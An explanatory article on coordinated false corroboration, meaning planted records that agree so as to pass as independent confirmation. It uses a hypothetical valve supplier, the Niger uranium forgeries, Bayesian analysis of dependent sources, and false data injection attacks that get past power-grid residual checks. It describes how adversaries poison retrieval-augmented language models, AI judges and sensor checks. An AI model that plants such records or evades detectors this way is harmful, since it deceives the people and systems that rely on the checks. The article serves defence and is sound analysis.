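# Data poisoning through coordinated false corroboration: how fabricated records can pass as independent confirmation

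## What is false corroboration?

False corroboration is agreement among several records that looks like independent confirmation but traces back to a single origin. A record here is anything a person or program reads as evidence for a claim, such as a web page, a database row, a scientific paper or a sensor reading. The agreement is often accidental, as when newspapers reprint one agency story, but an adversary can also create it by planting consistent false records in several places. Many automated systems trust a claim more when several sources repeat it, so planting such records works as an attack on them. This attack is a form of data poisoning, the corruption of a system through the data it takes in.

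In a hypothetical case, a hospital group buys its valves through a purchasing program that checks each new supplier. One applicant, Calder Valves, claims to have held a safety certificate for eight years but has none. One person has written three records that support the claim: an entry in a business directory, a short item on a trade news site and a supposed customer's account on a review site. When the program looks for the claim elsewhere, it finds all three. It approves the supplier because the sites have different owners, the records give the same date for the certificate, and nothing in them looks odd.

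The program would have rejected Calder Valves if the directory had been the only source, because its designers knew that anyone can submit a directory entry. They required three sources as a precaution.

### Why people ask for several sources

People can seldom check a claim themselves, so the next best thing is to ask several people who have. If those people worked separately, their mistakes will tend to differ, and they will all agree on a false claim only if several unrelated errors or lies happen to match. This is why investigators look for a second eyewitness and engineers fit an aircraft with more than one airspeed sensor.

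Corroboration requires sources that gathered their information separately, and separate publishers do not guarantee that. If one person saw a road accident and another only heard about it from the first, their statements count as one source, however many newspapers print them. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) note in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that the newsroom rule requiring two sources means two independent sources, and that a wire story printed in dozens of papers counts once.

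The same researchers measured how far a count of publications can mislead. They took 200,000 English-language news articles published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019, and their software linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from, leaving out the matches for many copied articles, and because the software compared wording and so could miss retold stories. They then sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause, using labels that an AI assistant drafted and two of the researchers partly checked. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same agency story. Another 40 came from papers with a common owner, 22 from syndicated material such as columns and public-radio pieces, 8 from a press release and 1 from a site that republishes other outlets' work. The remaining 27 were false matches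 on boilerplate such as login pages. Common ownership and syndication together accounted for more pairs than agency stories did, and they are harder to spot than an agency story, which a casual reader would probably recognise as one story.

Some designers of AI systems have started to build in checks that corroborating sources are independent. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents modelled on isnad, the chain of transmission by which Islamic scholars judge a reported saying of the Prophet. The system upgrades a weakly attested claim only when an independent chain supports it. For one test, the designers left out two volumes of a work because they shared authors with the first. They also ran eight control cases in which the system should refuse the upgrade, including records with a common upstream source and agents built on the same family of models. It refused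 in all eight. The test is small, but these cases illustrate how two agents can lack independence even when neither has read the other's output.

### Four ways in which records come to agree

| Case | How the agreement arises | The Calder Valves version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reports | Each source gathers its own information | The directory's staff telephone the certifying body, a reporter inspects the certificate at the factory, and a customer looks it up in the official register |
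| Copies | One record derives from an earlier one, word for word, edited or reworded | The news site and the reviewer take the claim from the directory |
| Collusion | Sources coordinate on a false claim, and each writes its own text | Three friends of the owner settle on a story and each write it up |
| Shared origin | Honest sources each draw on the same document or informant | The directory's staff, the reporter and the customer all read the company's brochure and believe it |

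It helps to count the evidence roots in each case, meaning the original observations, documents or acts of fact-gathering from which the records come. Three independent reports have three roots. In the other rows, the three records share one root or, in the case of collusion, one invention.

Software can find copies by searching for text that resembles the original, unless somebody has reworded it thoroughly. Colluding sources show no such resemblance to one another, and Metales and colleagues, whose own defence works by finding copies, call collusion an open problem. The person behind Calder Valves can paste one paragraph into three sites, which produces copies, or write three fresh texts in three voices. A program that compares wording cannot tell those texts from collusion, though one person wrote them all. Both methods produce coordinated false corroboration, the kind that an adversary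 arranges.

With a shared origin there may be nobody to blame except the author of the brochure. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a limit on what such reports can add. Write Θ for the fact in question, E for the evidence, and Y for the whole set of reports that people or programs derive from E and from nothing else. Then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Ten readers of the brochure cannot between them know more about the certificate than the brochure itself reveals. This does not make the second reader useless. The first may have overlooked the certificate number on the back page, and a second report that includes it is worth having. But the ceiling stays where it was, and no number of further readers will raise it.

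### Circular reporting and the Niger forgeries

Journalists and intelligence officers have an older name for false corroboration, circular reporting. One piece of information travels by several routes and appears to be several pieces. Sometimes a source that repeats a claim is then used to support the original. In 2009 somebody entered 1991 on Wikipedia as the release year of the Casio F-91W wristwatch, and the BBC repeated the year in a 2011 article. Primary sources gave the year as 1989, but Wikipedia's editors now had trouble removing the error because they ordinarily trust the BBC.

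The best-known case concerns uranium from Niger and fed into the American argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Someone forged papers, in French and Italian, about a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a lightly refined uranium ore. FBI files that the advocacy group IRmep reproduces in *Background: The Niger Uranium Forgeries* list notes between Niger's embassy in Rome and Iraq's embassy to the Vatican, telexes, internal government correspondence and the sales accord. The bureau concluded that the forger had pasted invented text onto Niger government stationery. Rocco Martino, a former Italian spy who sold bits of intelligence, then offered the papers around Europe. He asked French intelligence for $100,000 and an Italian magazine for about $18,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die*.

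The papers reached Washington only in October 2002, but reports of their contents had been arriving for a year. In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. CIA analysts were cautious at first, and wrote in a bulletin of 18 October that there was "no corroboration from other sources", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The White House, the CIA, and the Wilsons*. In February 2002 the same service sent a second report, with what it said was the verbatim text of the agreement. The added detail impressed some analysts, partly because it fitted earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in 1999, but it came from the same service and so was not a second source. A week later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own report, so the claim now circulated under another agency's name.

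Even an attempt to check the claim strengthened it. The CIA sent a retired diplomat, Joseph Wilson, to Niger, and he concluded that a sale was highly unlikely. But he also reported that a former prime minister remembered an Iraqi delegation wanting to discuss trade in 1999 and had taken this to mean uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in its *Niger Conclusions* (2004) that, for most analysts, the report on Wilson's trip made the original reports more credible. In September 2002 the British government publicly alleged that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In October a reporter from the Italian magazine took Martino's papers to the American embassy in Rome to ask whether they were genuine, and the embassy forwarded copies.

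An official in Washington could by then point to several reports from an allied service, a Pentagon report, a British government paper and what looked like the original documents. The Los Angeles Times reviewed these seemingly independent reports and concluded that they rested on the forgeries. One intelligence official told the newspaper that it "seemed like we were hearing it from lots of places" but was "the same bad information coming in different doors".

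Reading the documents was enough to discredit them. French technicians had judged them fakes on sight earlier in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies in February 2003, and one of its inspectors, Jacques Baute, used a Google search to find that a letter from 2000 cited Niger's constitution of 1965, although the country had changed its constitution in 1999. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the papers were "not authentic", as Penketh (2003) reported in *Baradei says US reports were false*. Four days later the CIA accepted this in a memorandum, *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). American agencies had held copies since October 2002, but the Senate committee found that analysts had not read them carefully enough to notice the obvious problems.

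The Niger papers were forged, but it is less clear how far anyone intended them to produce false corroboration. In 2005 the FBI told the Italian government that the papers were "more likely part of a criminal scheme for financial gain" than an effort to influence American policy. Its spokesman named no forger and gave no reasons, CBS News reported in *FBI: Niger Documents 'Fraudulent'*, and Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had asked for the investigation, withheld judgement. In a 2007 draft reply to Rockefeller, reproduced by IRmep, FBI officials again rejected the idea of a campaign to sway opinion. Martino maintained that he had thought the papers were genuine until late 2002. None of this establishes that anyone sent the claim through several routes so that they would confirm one another. A man with one set of papers and several possible customers can produce that effect without planning it.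 The Niger affair therefore combines deliberate forgery with false corroboration, but the evidence does not show that the corroboration was coordinated.

Not all of the evidence has been conclusively traced to Martino's papers. British officials have said that they had more than one source and did not see the forgeries until March 2003, and a parliamentary report called their analysis credible. The British refused to show the CIA the underlying intelligence, so the Americans could not tell how many independent sources it had. A telephone tip to a US Navy investigator in Marseilles about barrels of yellowcake in a warehouse in Benin may also have had a separate origin. An American attaché who went to the warehouse saw what appeared to be bales of cotton.

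### Data poisoning, retrieval and Sybil attacks

In the Niger case, analysts miscounted the sources. Programs now do much of this counting, and three ideas from computer security explain how an adversary can exploit these programs.

The oldest form of data poisoning targets training. An adversary who adds bad examples to a model's training data, such as mislabelled photographs of stop signs, can teach it a mistake without touching its code. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled for the American standards institute NIST, lists poisoning of predictive models alongside evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a finished model, and attacks on privacy. Some poisoning needs only one record or dataset, but coordinated false corroboration needs more than one, and they must agree.

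False corroboration can also affect a model's answers without being in its training data. Many language models now answer by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, a search program picks out a handful of documents that seem relevant from a collection, which may be a company's files or the open web. The software then gives the model the text of those documents along with the question, and the model composes its answer from both. This lets the model use facts newer or more specialised than those in its training data, but it also lets anyone who can get a document into the collection, and get the search program to pick it, influence the answer. If the purchasing program in the invented case works this way, the three records about Calder Valves are among the documents it fetches.

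A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence by posing as many separate participants. For example, one person might open a thousand accounts to win an online vote, or run most of the machines in a network that makes decisions by majority. The usual defences verify identities or make new ones harder to create. False corroboration resembles a Sybil attack, but the identities may all be real. The directory, the news site and the review site in the example are separate businesses with separate owners, and each would pass an identity check. The purchasing program needs to detect that their information has a common author, which an identity check does not reveal.

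### Systems that rely on agreement

Any system that draws on several records needs an aggregator, a rule or model that combines them into one verdict. Aggregators differ a good deal, and so do their vulnerabilities to fabricated records.

In AI search, the aggregator is usually the language model itself. It reads the pages that the search program fetched and writes one answer. No explicit rule sets how much weight it gives three pages that agree against one that disagrees. Fact-checking agents search for evidence on a particular claim and return a verdict, which other software may act on. Metales and colleagues study a related system in which one model keeps learning from the news, and a second model, the judge, must approve each claim before the first learns it. If the judge approves a false claim, the first model learns it as true.

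False corroboration can also arise when databases are merged. A company that combines several lists of suppliers will find that they disagree about addresses, owners and certificates, and a common remedy is to keep whichever value appears in the most lists. This works well against scattered typing errors but badly when two of the lists contain data from the same broker, because the broker's errors are then counted twice.

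Sensor networks also use corroboration to check measurements. A flood-warning system may take the middle value from three gauges on one stretch of river, so that a single broken gauge cannot set the reading. But two gauges that report the same false value can set it. If both take their calibration from one file, an attacker may only need to change that file.

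## How much should agreement between sources count?

When a second source repeats a claim, an aggregator has to determine how much more probable that makes the claim. Probability theory gives an exact answer if you know how the two reports were produced. The purchasing program in the Calder Valves case lacked this information, as such software usually does.

### Two reports that agree

Suppose a buyer at the hospital group has no idea whether Calder Valves holds its certificate and thinks yes and no equally likely. The buyer looks in the business directory, which lists the certificate. The directory has an accuracy of 0.7: it lists a certificate with probability 0.7 when the company has one, and with probability 0.3 when it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

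odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. For the directory it is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.33 to 1, a probability of 0.70.

The buyer then finds the same claim on the trade news site, which is as accurate as the directory. If the site's reporter checked the claim independently, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 5.44, and the probability rises to about 0.845. A third such source would raise it to 0.927. But if the reporter copied the directory, the item would have appeared whether or not the certificate existed, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.70.

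Multiplying the ratios requires conditional independence. With A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two reports, the condition is

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

This means that reading the directory would not help someone who already knew the truth about the certificate to predict the news item. Independent reports may still agree often, because both depend on the same fact. The condition rules out any other connection between them, especially errors that tend to occur together.

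### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem about witnesses. In a 1946 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". He argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable even if each witness deserves little trust, because false witnesses have so many stories to choose from that they are unlikely to pick the same one.

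Suppose each record also dates the certificate, and 101 dates are equally likely beforehand. A source names the right date with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks one of the 100 wrong dates at random. One source is then right with probability 0.70, as before. If two independent sources name the same date, the odds that they are right are 544 to 1, because they are very unlikely to pick the same wrong date by chance. If one copied the other, the probability is still 0.70. A matching detail is therefore strong extra evidence only when the sources are independent. One person wrote all three Calder Valves records and could make the dates match with no extra effort.

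Lewis thought that each witness needed at least some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, who at the time defended the view that beliefs can be justified solely by fitting together, replied in 1985 that independence alone was enough. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right if independence means conditional independence. A worthless witness has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, Lewis himself used a weaker notion of independence, under which worthless reports can sometimes jointly support a claim.

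In general, a program can't safely trust a set of records just because the records are highly coherent. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, recounts two proofs, from 2003 and 2005, that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of beliefs is more probable, even when the beliefs are somewhat reliable and people hold them independently. On some measures, greater coherence makes it more likely that the sources are reliable, at least in simple cases. That result is some help when the sources are honest, but it assumes they are independent, and an adversary fakes that independence.

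People tend to trust a witness less after hearing an improbable story, but McGrew argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a second, independent witness can restore the lost credibility. A claim that is improbable only because it is specific, such as a winning lottery number, does not reduce the witness's credibility.

*Corroboration* (Gardiner, 2023) argues that probabilities don't capture all of this, because corroborating evidence also rules out ways in which the original evidence could have misled. For example, a reporter who inspects the certificate at the factory rules out the possibility that the directory printed whatever the company submitted. Copying the directory rules out nothing, so this account agrees with the probabilistic one that a copy adds no support.

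### Jurors who saw the same evidence

The most famous result on agreement is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. It assumes that voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and that each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% of the time in a group of eleven.

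A secret ballot does not make voters independent in this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Voters who never speak to one another may still have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, and each of these common causes makes their errors coincide. Considering each possible state of the common causes separately restores independence. But in some of those states, such as when a lying witness seems honest, voters are more often wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and show that the right one depends on how causes connect the people involved.

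A criminal trial is a clear case of a common cause, because none of the jurors saw the crime and all of them heard the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. They also assume that jurors interpret the evidence independently, and that each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. The majority of a large jury will then almost certainly reach the ideal interpretation. But that interpretation can be wrong, and as the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

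For simplicity, suppose also that jurors interpret all bodies of evidence equally well. However large the jury, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous guilty verdict can then never exceed

P(evidence points to guilt | guilty) / P(evidence points to guilt | innocent)

If the evidence points the right way 95% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the limit on the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Starting from even odds, belief in guilt can approach 0.95 but never pass it. A court that demands more than 0.95 could not convict even on the vote of the "ten-million-member jury" that Dietrich and List imagine. In much the same way, more analysts could have interpreted the reports about the Niger papers better, but that would not have made the papers genuine.

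### Copies that look like confirmation

Dietrich and List take it as known that the jurors share their evidence. A program that reads web pages usually has no such knowledge, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* examines what follows. Its central definition concerns a new report Z that arrives when a system already holds reports R about some fact Θ. The new report is redundant, an "epistemic Sybil extension", if

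I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I is mutual information, here calculated for someone who has already read R. Such a report leaves the correct belief exactly where it was. The wording of Z plays no part in the definition, so a fluent rewrite in another language can be redundant, and two identical sentences can both be informative if their authors made separate observations.

Whether a source is redundant depends on what the system already holds. A news item copied from the directory is redundant only for a program that has already read the directory. A language model's rewrite is a less obvious case, because the model may correct or supplement the original with information from its training. The rewrite is then no longer strictly redundant, even though nobody has checked any of it.

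Neither this definition nor the paper's "no-minting" result, the ceiling on what ten readers of one brochure can know between them, helps a system that cannot tell where its reports came from. Two reports of accuracy 0.7 that both say yes justify a belief of 0.845 if they are independent and 0.700 if one is a copy. A rule that receives only the reports must return the same number in both situations. The best compromise is about 0.772, halfway between, which is wrong by 0.072 either way. For any accuracy p above one half, the unavoidable error is

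p(1−p)(2p−1) / (2[p² + (1−p)²])

This theorem grants the rule full knowledge of how accurate each source is, so better estimates of reliability do not help.

The theorem shows that no single answer is right in both situations, but a system that can estimate the chance of copying can still give an answer that is right on average. For example, if half of such second reports are copies, two agreeing reports justify a belief of about 0.753. Similar wording is one clue to the chance of copying, though the theorem implies that it is not proof. Provenance is a better clue, but it cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded.

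### Between a copy and an independent report

Most related reports are neither pure copies nor fully independent. Suppose several people read one company's accounts to estimate its revenue. The accounts themselves may be wrong, and each reader may also make a slip. Averaging many readings removes the slips and leaves the error in the accounts. In the notation of *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, the accounts have error variance σ², a measure of how far they tend to stray from the truth, and each reading adds independent error with variance ν². The average of m readings then has error variance

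σ² + ν²/m

which can never fall below σ². Let ρ be the shared part of a single reading's variance, σ²/(σ² + ν²). The m readings are worth

m / [1 + ρ(m−1)]

independent ones, so each counts at a discount of 1/[1 + ρ(m−1)]. If ρ is 0, they count in full. If it is 1, they count as one reading between them.

In tests with a small language model that read invented company memos, ρ was about 0.33. At that value, three readings are worth 1.8 independent ones, ten are worth 2.5, and no number of readings is worth more than about 3. But these figures assume that the readers' slips are unrelated, and repeated runs of one model tend to make the same slips. The correlation between slips in the tests was about 0.72, which raises the effective ρ to 0.81 and reduces the value of ten readings to 1.2 independent ones.

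The discount is exact when errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports is equally correlated. Yes-or-no reports need a different calculation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) does this for sources that each issue three reports, where each report is right with probability 0.65 and the correlation between the reports' correctness varies. With no correlation, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent ones. They are worth 1.702 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.274 at 0.6, and exactly one at 1. The formula for normal errors would give 1.875 and 1.364 for the two middle cases, which slightly overstates the reports' value.

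A popular remedy is to count each source only once. This rule is exactly right for perfect copies, but in every other case in Shao and colleagues' calculation it discards some evidence. When three reports share only a label and err independently, it discards two thirds of the evidence. Engineers face the same trade-off when they combine sensor readings with unknown correlations. A method called covariance intersection protects them from overconfidence whatever the correlation is, but it wastes information when the sensors are independent.

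### How a source fails

So far, independence has always been worth having. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that this depends on what an unreliable source does. In their model an instrument is either perfect, with probability r, or a randomiser that gives a positive reading with probability a regardless of the facts. They asked whether two positive readings are more convincing when they come from two instruments or from the same one. Two instruments are better only if

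1 − 2(1−a)(1−r) > 0

With r and a both at 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 9 for two instruments and 5 for one. With both at 0.2, it is about 5.1 for two instruments and 7.3 for one. A randomiser that seldom gives a positive reading is unlikely to give two in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument works. But if a dubious instrument is prone to positive readings and confirms one weak prediction of a theory after another, the most likely explanation may be that it confirms everything, and a second success can then lower confidence in the theory.

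These results hold only if an unreliable source gives a fresh random answer each time, like a coin toss. But a directory that prints whatever companies submit will give the same wrong answer on every visit. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random sources with systematically biased ones and found that independent sources again gave stronger support than fully dependent ones, though in intermediate cases more independence did not always mean stronger support. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable instrument gives wholly irrelevant information in both models, and builds another model with a different account of reliability and unreliability. Anyone applying this work to planted records should therefore start from the fact that the records all share a bias towards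 one answer.

### When one party may control every source

Let c be the probability that one party controls all n sources and makes them assert a claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise the sources are independent, and each has accuracy p. If all n assert the claim, the likelihood ratio is

[c + (1−c)pⁿ] / [c + (1−c)(1−p)ⁿ]

The numerator is the probability that all the sources agree when the claim is true, and the denominator is the same probability when it is false. The numerator can't exceed 1, and the denominator can't fall below c, the probability that somebody controls the sources, so the ratio can't exceed 1/c. If c is one in a hundred, the sources' agreement can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most a hundred, however many sources there are and however accurate they are.

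For sources of accuracy 0.9 and c = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Agreeing sources | Likelihood ratio if certainly independent | Likelihood ratio with c = 0.01 | Chance that one party controls the sources, if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 9% |
| 2 | 81 | 41 | 50% |
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 91% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59 | 99.9% |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 36 | over 99.99% |

A small suspicion of an attack hardly matters with one source, because an honest mistake is much more likely than an attack. With three sources, the same suspicion cuts the ratio to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Honest sources rarely all make the same mistake, so when three agree on something false, an attack is by far the most likely reason. Asking for several sources therefore removes most accidental errors but not deliberate ones.

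Doubt about whether sources are independent weakens corroboration most for claims that were improbable to begin with. If a claim starts with one chance in a thousand, three sources that are certainly independent raise its probability to 42%. If there is a 1% chance that the sources are not independent (c = 0.01), they raise it to only about 6%, and adding more such sources could not raise it above about 9%.

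The ratio in the table falls after three sources because perfect agreement begins to look suspicious. Ten honest sources with accuracy 0.9 would all confirm a true claim only about 35% of the time, whereas controlled sources always agree. The fall depends on the aggregator noticing when an honest source denies the claim or doesn't mention it. A search program that collects only pages mentioning the certificate would miss the sources that don't. If honest sources always confirm true claims and err only by confirming one false claim in ten, the ratio climbs towards 100 and stays there. The ceiling of 1/c applies in both cases.

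*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studied the accidental counterpart, a hidden fault that makes every test come out the same way. One example, a police line-up, assumes that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, based on experiments with eyewitnesses. It also assumes a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and the probability falls with each witness after the third. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

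The researchers connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty. Their calculation supports the rule as a protection against hidden bias, with the caveat that judges who confer are not independent. The rule would be a poor protection against an adversary who knew about it, because someone who can plant ten records can make one of them disagree.

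Their example from cryptography comes closest to the formula above. Computers check whether a large number is prime with a test that wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so k repetitions should bring the risk down to 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory fault could make the program pass every number. If the probability of such a fault is p_f, the true risk is

4⁻ᵏ(1−p_f) + p_f

and no number of repetitions can bring it below p_f. This is the bottom line of the likelihood ratio, with p_f in the place of c. Gunn and colleagues estimated p_f at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month in ordinary memory, which sounds negligible but is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that cryptographers usually accept. Further tests would not help. Memory that corrects its own errors would, because it makes the fault itself rarer.

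Dietrich and List's jury result has the same limit, 1/c, if evidence always points the right way for true claims and misleads with probability c for false ones. But in their model extra votes never lower confidence, because jurors are no more unanimous about misleading evidence than about sound evidence. Controlled sources are more unanimous when the evidence is misleading, so a very long run of agreement can count against a claim.

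The buyer still needs a value for c, which is harder to estimate than the accuracy of a directory. Because the ceiling on the likelihood ratio depends only on the denominator, c should be the chance that somebody would plant all the records if the claim were false, not the share of fabricated claims on the web as a whole. A supplier with no certificate and a contract to win has a strong motive to plant them. If one in five such suppliers would plant three records, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5, and a probability of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.83. Two sources of accuracy 0.7 would justify more confidence than that if they were certainly independent.

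The formula also assumes that the adversary reaches every source or none, so a buyer can learn more by consulting a source the adversary cannot reach. With c back at 0.01, adding a fourth website that the same party could control would change the ratio from 67 to 65. If the buyer instead telephones the certifying body, which the applicant cannot influence and which is also 90% accurate, its confirmation raises the ratio ninefold, to about 600.

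## How does it differ from ordinary data poisoning?

Ordinary data poisoning can work with a single false record. Coordinated false corroboration needs at least two that fit together. This is harder for the attacker, but it defeats a check that stops most single errors. In an electricity grid, for example, one meter reads 40 megawatts on a power line, a second reads 60 on another line, and a third reads 100 where the lines join. The control centre's software adds the first two readings and compares the sum with the third.

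If somebody changes the first reading to 50, the readings no longer add up to the total and the software raises an alarm. It can't tell which of the three meters is wrong, but an operator knows to look. If the same person also changes the total to 110, the check passes. The false total even supports the false reading, because anyone who distrusts the first meter can subtract the unaltered reading of 60 from 110 and get 50.

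### Errors that fit the equations

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described this weakness for grids of any size. Write x for the quantities the operator wants to know, z for the meter readings and e for the meters' small random errors. Then

z = Hx + e

where H is a matrix that converts the state of the grid into readings. Its entries depend on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. In the example, x holds the flows on the two lines, and H turns them into the first flow, the second flow and their sum. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and then measures how badly it still fits:

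‖z − Hx̂‖

The software raises an alarm if the residual, the overall mismatch between the meter readings and its best estimate, exceeds a threshold. Suppose three equally accurate meters read 50 and 60 for two quantities and 100 for their sum. The best estimates of the two quantities are 46.7 and 56.7. These miss each of the three readings by 3.3, which gives a residual of about 5.8 (the square root of the sum of the squared misses).

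Now suppose that an attacker adds errors of the form a = Hc, where c can be anything the attacker likes. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The terms in c cancel, so if the honest readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large the error. In the example, c = (10, 0) gives a = (10, 0, 10), which adds 10 to the first reading and to the total.

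The attacker supplies exactly the readings that accurate meters would give if the grid were in a different state. Likewise, the Calder Valves records are the ones you would expect if the company had its certificate, so a program that only compares them with one another will find nothing wrong.

Engineers already had methods for detecting groups of bad readings from faulty meters, including those with related errors. But as Liu and colleagues pointed out, all these methods relied on bad readings producing a large residual.

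The number of meters an attacker needs depends on how freely the attacker can choose them. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, controlling any m − n + 1 meters is always enough. The example has three meters and two unknowns, so any two meters are enough. With the first two, the attacker raises one reading, lowers the other and leaves the total unchanged.

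An attacker who can pick the meters often needs far fewer than the general rule requires. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, ten meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity, while the general rule would require more than 800. Each quantity affects only a few meters, so only those have to agree. Extra meters elsewhere in the grid add no protection, just as a thousand honest web pages about valves do not protect the purchasing program if only three mention the certificate.

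### Limits of the meter attack

The attack is harder in practice than in the equations. Liu and colleagues noted that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally known only to the control centre. The attacker must also alter the readings of meters, often in guarded substations, and experienced operators may still notice something odd. Islam (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, adds that an outsider rarely gains write access to every sensor, so the altered readings must also be consistent with the untouched ones.

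The proof also relies on the DC model, a linear approximation of the grid. Real control centres most likely use the more accurate, nonlinear AC model, and studies differ on how much protection the AC model gives. According to *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021), it easily exposes attacks designed for the DC model. But in one simulation in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020), such an attack had only a 20% chance of triggering the AC alarm. The size of the error may explain part of the difference, since *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) notes that an AC check catches a DC attack when the error is too large.

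In any case, the nonlinear model has undetectable errors of its own. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives their form, which in the notation used here is

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

where h is the nonlinear function that replaces H. To use it, the attacker needs to know the current state of the grid as well as its layout.

Some attackers need no model of the grid because they train a neural network on past readings to generate plausible new ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports a flaw in three attacks of this type. The network learns the predictable part of the readings but not the random noise of real meters, so its fakes fit the equations too well. The standard test, which flags only residuals that are too large, caught at most 5% of the fakes.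 A test that also flags residuals that are too small caught up to 99%, with about as many false alarms as the standard test. Unusually good agreement was a sign of fabrication here, much as unanimous witnesses can be a sign of a biased line-up. The study did not test attackers who adapt to the second test.

A more general defence is to keep some meters out of the attacker's reach. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements, enough to determine the whole state of the grid, is necessary and sufficient to detect the attack. In the example, that means protecting two of the three meters. The attacker can then change only one, and the sum exposes the change. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that it is a very strong assumption that any meter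 can be protected absolutely. They assume instead that a meter's safety depends on how much the defender spends on it, and look for the cheapest adequate defence.

### One bad record or several that agree

The same contrast applies to web pages, databases and other records. The table compares coordinated false corroboration with single-point poisoning, which does not rely on agreement between sources.

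| | Single-point poisoning | Coordinated false corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | One record, dataset or source | Several sources that appear to be separate |
| Check defeated | Inspection of individual records, if there is any | A requirement that sources agree |
| Access needed | The ability to add or change data in one place | The same ability in several places |
| Knowledge needed | How to get past the checks in that place | Which sources the system consults, and which details must match |
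| Number of records | One may be enough, though some attacks need hundreds | At least two, and enough to meet the system's threshold or outweigh honest records |
| Trace left | Often a conflict with other records, or something odd in the record itself | Little or no conflict among the planted records, but perhaps shared wording, timing or origin |
| Cleaning up | Remove the bad data and redo whatever depended on it | Find all the planted records, because those that remain still support one another |

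An attacker has no reason to fabricate corroborating records unless the system checks for agreement. Checking for agreement therefore helps somewhat even when an attacker can fake it, because it makes the attack harder.

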